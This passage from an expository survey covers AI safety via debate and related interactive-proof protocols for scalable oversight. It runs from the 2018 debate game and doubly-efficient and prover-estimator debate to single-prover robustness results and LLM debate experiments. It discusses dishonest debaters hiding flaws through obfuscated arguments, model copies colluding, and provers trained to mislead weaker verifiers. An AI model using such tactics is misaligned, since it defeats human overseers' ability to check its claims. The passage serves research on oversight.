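Alice can make an opening statement and answer every reply Bob might give until the judge agrees with her. A judge who hears only Alice can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs that the judge can check.

The theorem assumes optimal play, so both debaters must find the best reply, however much computing that takes. In practice, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether it is as an empirical question. They also worry that judges may reject a true argument because it contradicts the judges' existing beliefs.

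"AI Safety via Debate" used a small game about handwritten digits to test whether honesty wins when both sides play well. The judge was a neural network that could recognise a digit from a few pixels. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

| How the judge's pixels were chosen | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
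|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debate, with a liar who could change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debate, with a liar who had to commit to one false digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so they probably played close to optimally. But they could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater who uses words can misstate facts. The game also had no human judge. Irving and colleagues played an informal version in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but left formal tests with people for later.

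### Making honesty affordable

A debate protocol designed for debaters with unlimited computing power might require the honest side to search through every possible solution to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side does little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power.

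In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step. If the step is a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, the verifier asks a person that one question. If Alice is honest, she passes whichever step Bob names. If she has cheated, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by doing the work himself.

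Suppose the work takes *T* steps and each question to the oracle has length *l*. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem gives these costs:

- the honest debater's time is *T* log *T*
- the verifier's time is *l* log *T*
- the number of human judgements is constant

When *T* is a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The number of human judgements is the same for a ten-page contract as for a ten-thousand-page one. The verifier saves time by not reading the whole record. It can also question copies of a debater that have no memory of the debate, which makes it hard for a lying debater to keep its story consistent.

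People often disagree, so a second theorem treats each human answer as partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice states the probability that a person would call a particular study flawed, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

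Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires that changing every probability by at most a small amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times that amount. An average of many people's answers has a small *K*. Whether an odd number of people said yes has a large *K*, because changing one answer reverses the result. The honest debater's time is now *K*²*T* log *T* and the number of human judgements is proportional to *K*². The right side wins with probability at least 3/5, which the verifier can raise by repeating the debate.

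The number of answers the verifier needs does not grow with *T*, but it can still be enormous. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol has the verifier measure the disputed probability to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million answers. A practical system would presumably accept a rougher estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in Lean with different constants.

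The Lean proof supports the mathematics but not the assumptions about people and AI systems. Those assumptions are that the debaters predict human judgements accurately, that those judgements are right on the whole, and that a person with enough time could check the argument in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested none of these assumptions experimentally.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

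Alice's written record could be very long. The 2018 game avoids this by having the debaters expand only the part in dispute, but it is vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know something is wrong but neither can say where. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime with a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten groups and claims of each group that it contains no real factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and there is no known practical way to do that. He has to guess, and after several rounds he will almost certainly be disputing a true claim.

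In this example, the judge could run the same test as Bob and ignore the debate. The danger is greater when Bob has good reason to think the answer is wrong but no short way to prove it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having Bob estimate the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, which is easier than finding the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last subclaim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if wrong.

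For example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, nobody knows which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. To keep the example short, suppose a person can check whichever subclaim Alice picks. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw from both herself and Bob.

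Bob believes the main claim is false, and his estimates must also be consistent with that belief. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, there would be a 35% chance that all of them were true. He therefore assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which lets him say that exactly one is false.

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the debate, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

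- If Alice answers honestly, can answer every subclaim herself and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's limits her average reward to *c*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly and *η* is an error that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power.

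Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob's work grows in proportion to *q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 when *q* is 2 and about 11 billion when *q* is 10, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

The stability condition excludes many arguments. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, four times as much, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument has *q* steps and all of them must hold, as in a mathematical proof, *ρ* is *q*. The paper suggests leaving such proofs to Lean. Even with *ρ* at 4, training with ten rounds would take on the order of a million debates to give a useful signal.

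An honest Alice who can find only an unstable argument will lose even though she is right. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so when the protocol errs, it tends to reject a true claim rather than accept a false one.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and repaired the error and then joined as authors, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof builds this strategy from the correct answers to all the subclaims, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not tried this with language models, and they say it is still unclear which real arguments are stable.

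### Why a single prover is not enough in general

All these protocols need a second AI system that is about as capable as the first and has a reason to expose the first system's mistakes. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes or cooperate with each other. Classical interactive proofs need only one prover, but many of them stop working when the computation includes human judgement.

These protocols turn the program into a polynomial and evaluate it at random numbers. In the sumcheck example, every input was 0 or 1, but the verifier finished by computing *g*(2, 3, 6). A person's answer to a question isn't a polynomial that can be evaluated this way. A computer stores the question's text as zeros and ones, and nobody can say how they would answer a "question" that had a 2 or a 6 in place of a bit.

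A result *relativises* if it remains true no matter which oracle the prover and verifier can both consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem both fail for some oracles. The debate theorem relativises because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation with an oracle. Suppose a computation sends an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer reverses the result, and a verifier who checks 100 answers at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. A rival prover could point to the false answer, so the verifier would need to check only that one.

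### Two cases where one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, showed that a single prover is enough if the computation is *robust*. This means that its output stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, predicts the human answer to each question, and commits to the full list of questions and answers with hashes.
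2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed output from those answers.
3. The verifier picks about 2/*ε* entries at random and asks a person those questions. It rejects if any answer differs from the prover's.

If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are false, the random checks have at most a 13.5% chance of missing all of them, and more checks would lower that chance. If fewer are false, the output is still right because the computation is robust.

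The other special case is an oracle whose answers are given by a polynomial of limited degree. The table gives the number of oracle queries in each protocol. The first two rows leave out constant factors, and the protocols in those rows have a soundness error of 2<sup>−*σ*</sup>.

| Setting | Oracle queries | Provers it is secure against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | *σ*/*ε* | all |
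| Robust, with *d* stages of questions that depend on earlier answers | *σd*/*ε* | all |
| Robust, with hashes | 2/*ε* | those that cannot break the hash function |
| Oracle of limited degree | 1 | those that cannot break the hash function or solve a hard lattice problem |

A single query is enough in the last case because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone the verifier trusts must compute its value at the random point, which generally requires reading the whole database. We know of no such description of human judgement, so the robust case is more relevant to it.

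Some questions about human judgements are robust. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether most of 1,200 studies support a drug, and only 400 do. The system would have to misreport more than 200 studies, or one in six, to claim a majority. Twelve random checks would miss all the misreported studies about 11% of the time, and fifty would miss them about once in 9,000. But Chen and colleagues' definition requires robustness for every input, and a majority vote isn't robust when the result is 601 to 599. The company would need some assurance that the result will not be close.

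Other questions fit the condition poorly. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single false answer can hide a bad clause. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust. For a contract of 100 clauses with 11 people judging each, the computation would use 1,100 answers but tolerate only five false ones, because a prover could hide a bad clause by misreporting six. The verifier would therefore need about 440 checks, which is fewer than 1,100 but more than four times the work of asking one person about each clause.

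The honest prover must also predict human answers very accurately, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A prover that predicts 95% of them correctly would pass twelve checks only 54% of the time.

Chen and colleagues have proved their theorems but not yet run experiments. They say it is still an open question which realistic tasks are robust and whether the protocols can be efficient in practice. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if it lacks the computing power to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to specify.

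### Checking a trained model with few examples

Human judgement can also enter a task through labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who offers a trained model for $1 million and says it is 80% accurate. The buyer can test that figure on fresh examples, but can less easily tell whether 80% is good. Another model of the same kind might reach 95%, and training one to find out would defeat the purpose of buying.

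In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff defined a class of models as *verifiable* if an honest seller can convince the buyer to accept a model whose error is within *ε* of the best in the class, and no dishonest seller can make the buyer accept a worse one. Each condition may fail with a small probability *δ*.

For some classes, the buyer needs about √*d*/*ε*<sup>2.5</sup> labelled examples, where *d* measures the class's complexity. Training a model from scratch generally takes about *d*/*ε*². If *d* is a million and *ε* is 0.1, the buyer needs roughly 316,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The seller sends a simplified description of the data, and the buyer tests whether its own examples fit that description. Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that the buyer always needs at least about √*d*/*ε*² examples, or 100,000 here.

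The guarantee assumes that the buyer's examples come from the same source as the data the model will process. A spam filter that was nearly the best possible last year may be much worse than the best possible after spammers change their methods. The positive result also covers only particular classes of models, and it is unclear whether anything similar holds for large language models.

### Experiments with language models

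Many experiments on debate have used questions about long stories that the debaters can read and the judge cannot, or can read only briefly. The judge is weaker because it has less information, and the experiments do not show what happens when it also reasons less well than the debaters.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe conflicting earlier results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that it did, on the same questions. They attributed the difference to longer debates and to judges who could not read the story at all but could ask questions. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

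*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarises two other experiments from that year. Kenton and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including some in which the debaters were more capable models than the judge. Debate worked better than having one AI system argue for an answer, but only slightly better than a judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the gain may have been small because they had not trained the models to debate. Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and the judge became more accurate in debates but not when it heard from only one side.

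These results somewhat support the assumption that stronger debaters help the judge, mainly for reading comprehension. They provide little evidence about whether an honest debater would win against an opponent far more capable than the judge. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

A related approach trains the verifier as well. In a *prover–verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a prover sends one message to a weaker verifier, which then decides whether to accept. Kirchner and colleagues applied this to language models in 2024, mainly to make their answers easier for people to follow. Over several rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the best strategies in a one-message game need not form a valid proof system. They designed a many-message version whose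 best strategies do correspond to a valid proof system.

In their first experiment, as in the 1986 example, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same. They used 10,000 graphs of about ten points each and made some verifiers too small to solve the problem alone. With one prover and many messages, the verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Debate, the one-message game and a version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution if the verifier can question one prover. The result is therefore weak evidence about the protocols in general.

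In the second experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a written description. Half the programs were correct human solutions, and the rest were copies in which a model had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The multi-message protocols, with either one or two provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, while debate improved it less.

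Soundness concerns the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such items than the verifier alone, and the version with two cooperating provers had the fewest. When they changed the training method to stop the verifier from rejecting too often, every protocol improved on this measure, and debate did particularly well. The protocols' ranking therefore seems to depend on how the models are trained.

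Ten runs against one trained prover are still much weaker evidence than a soundness theorem, which covers every prover. The verifier also learned from programs already labelled as correct or faulty. For questions that depend on human judgement, people would have to supply those labels, and they may not reliably label work they don't understand. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this kind of training also rewards a powerful prover for misleading a weaker verifier, and that a model could use that skill to manipulate people.
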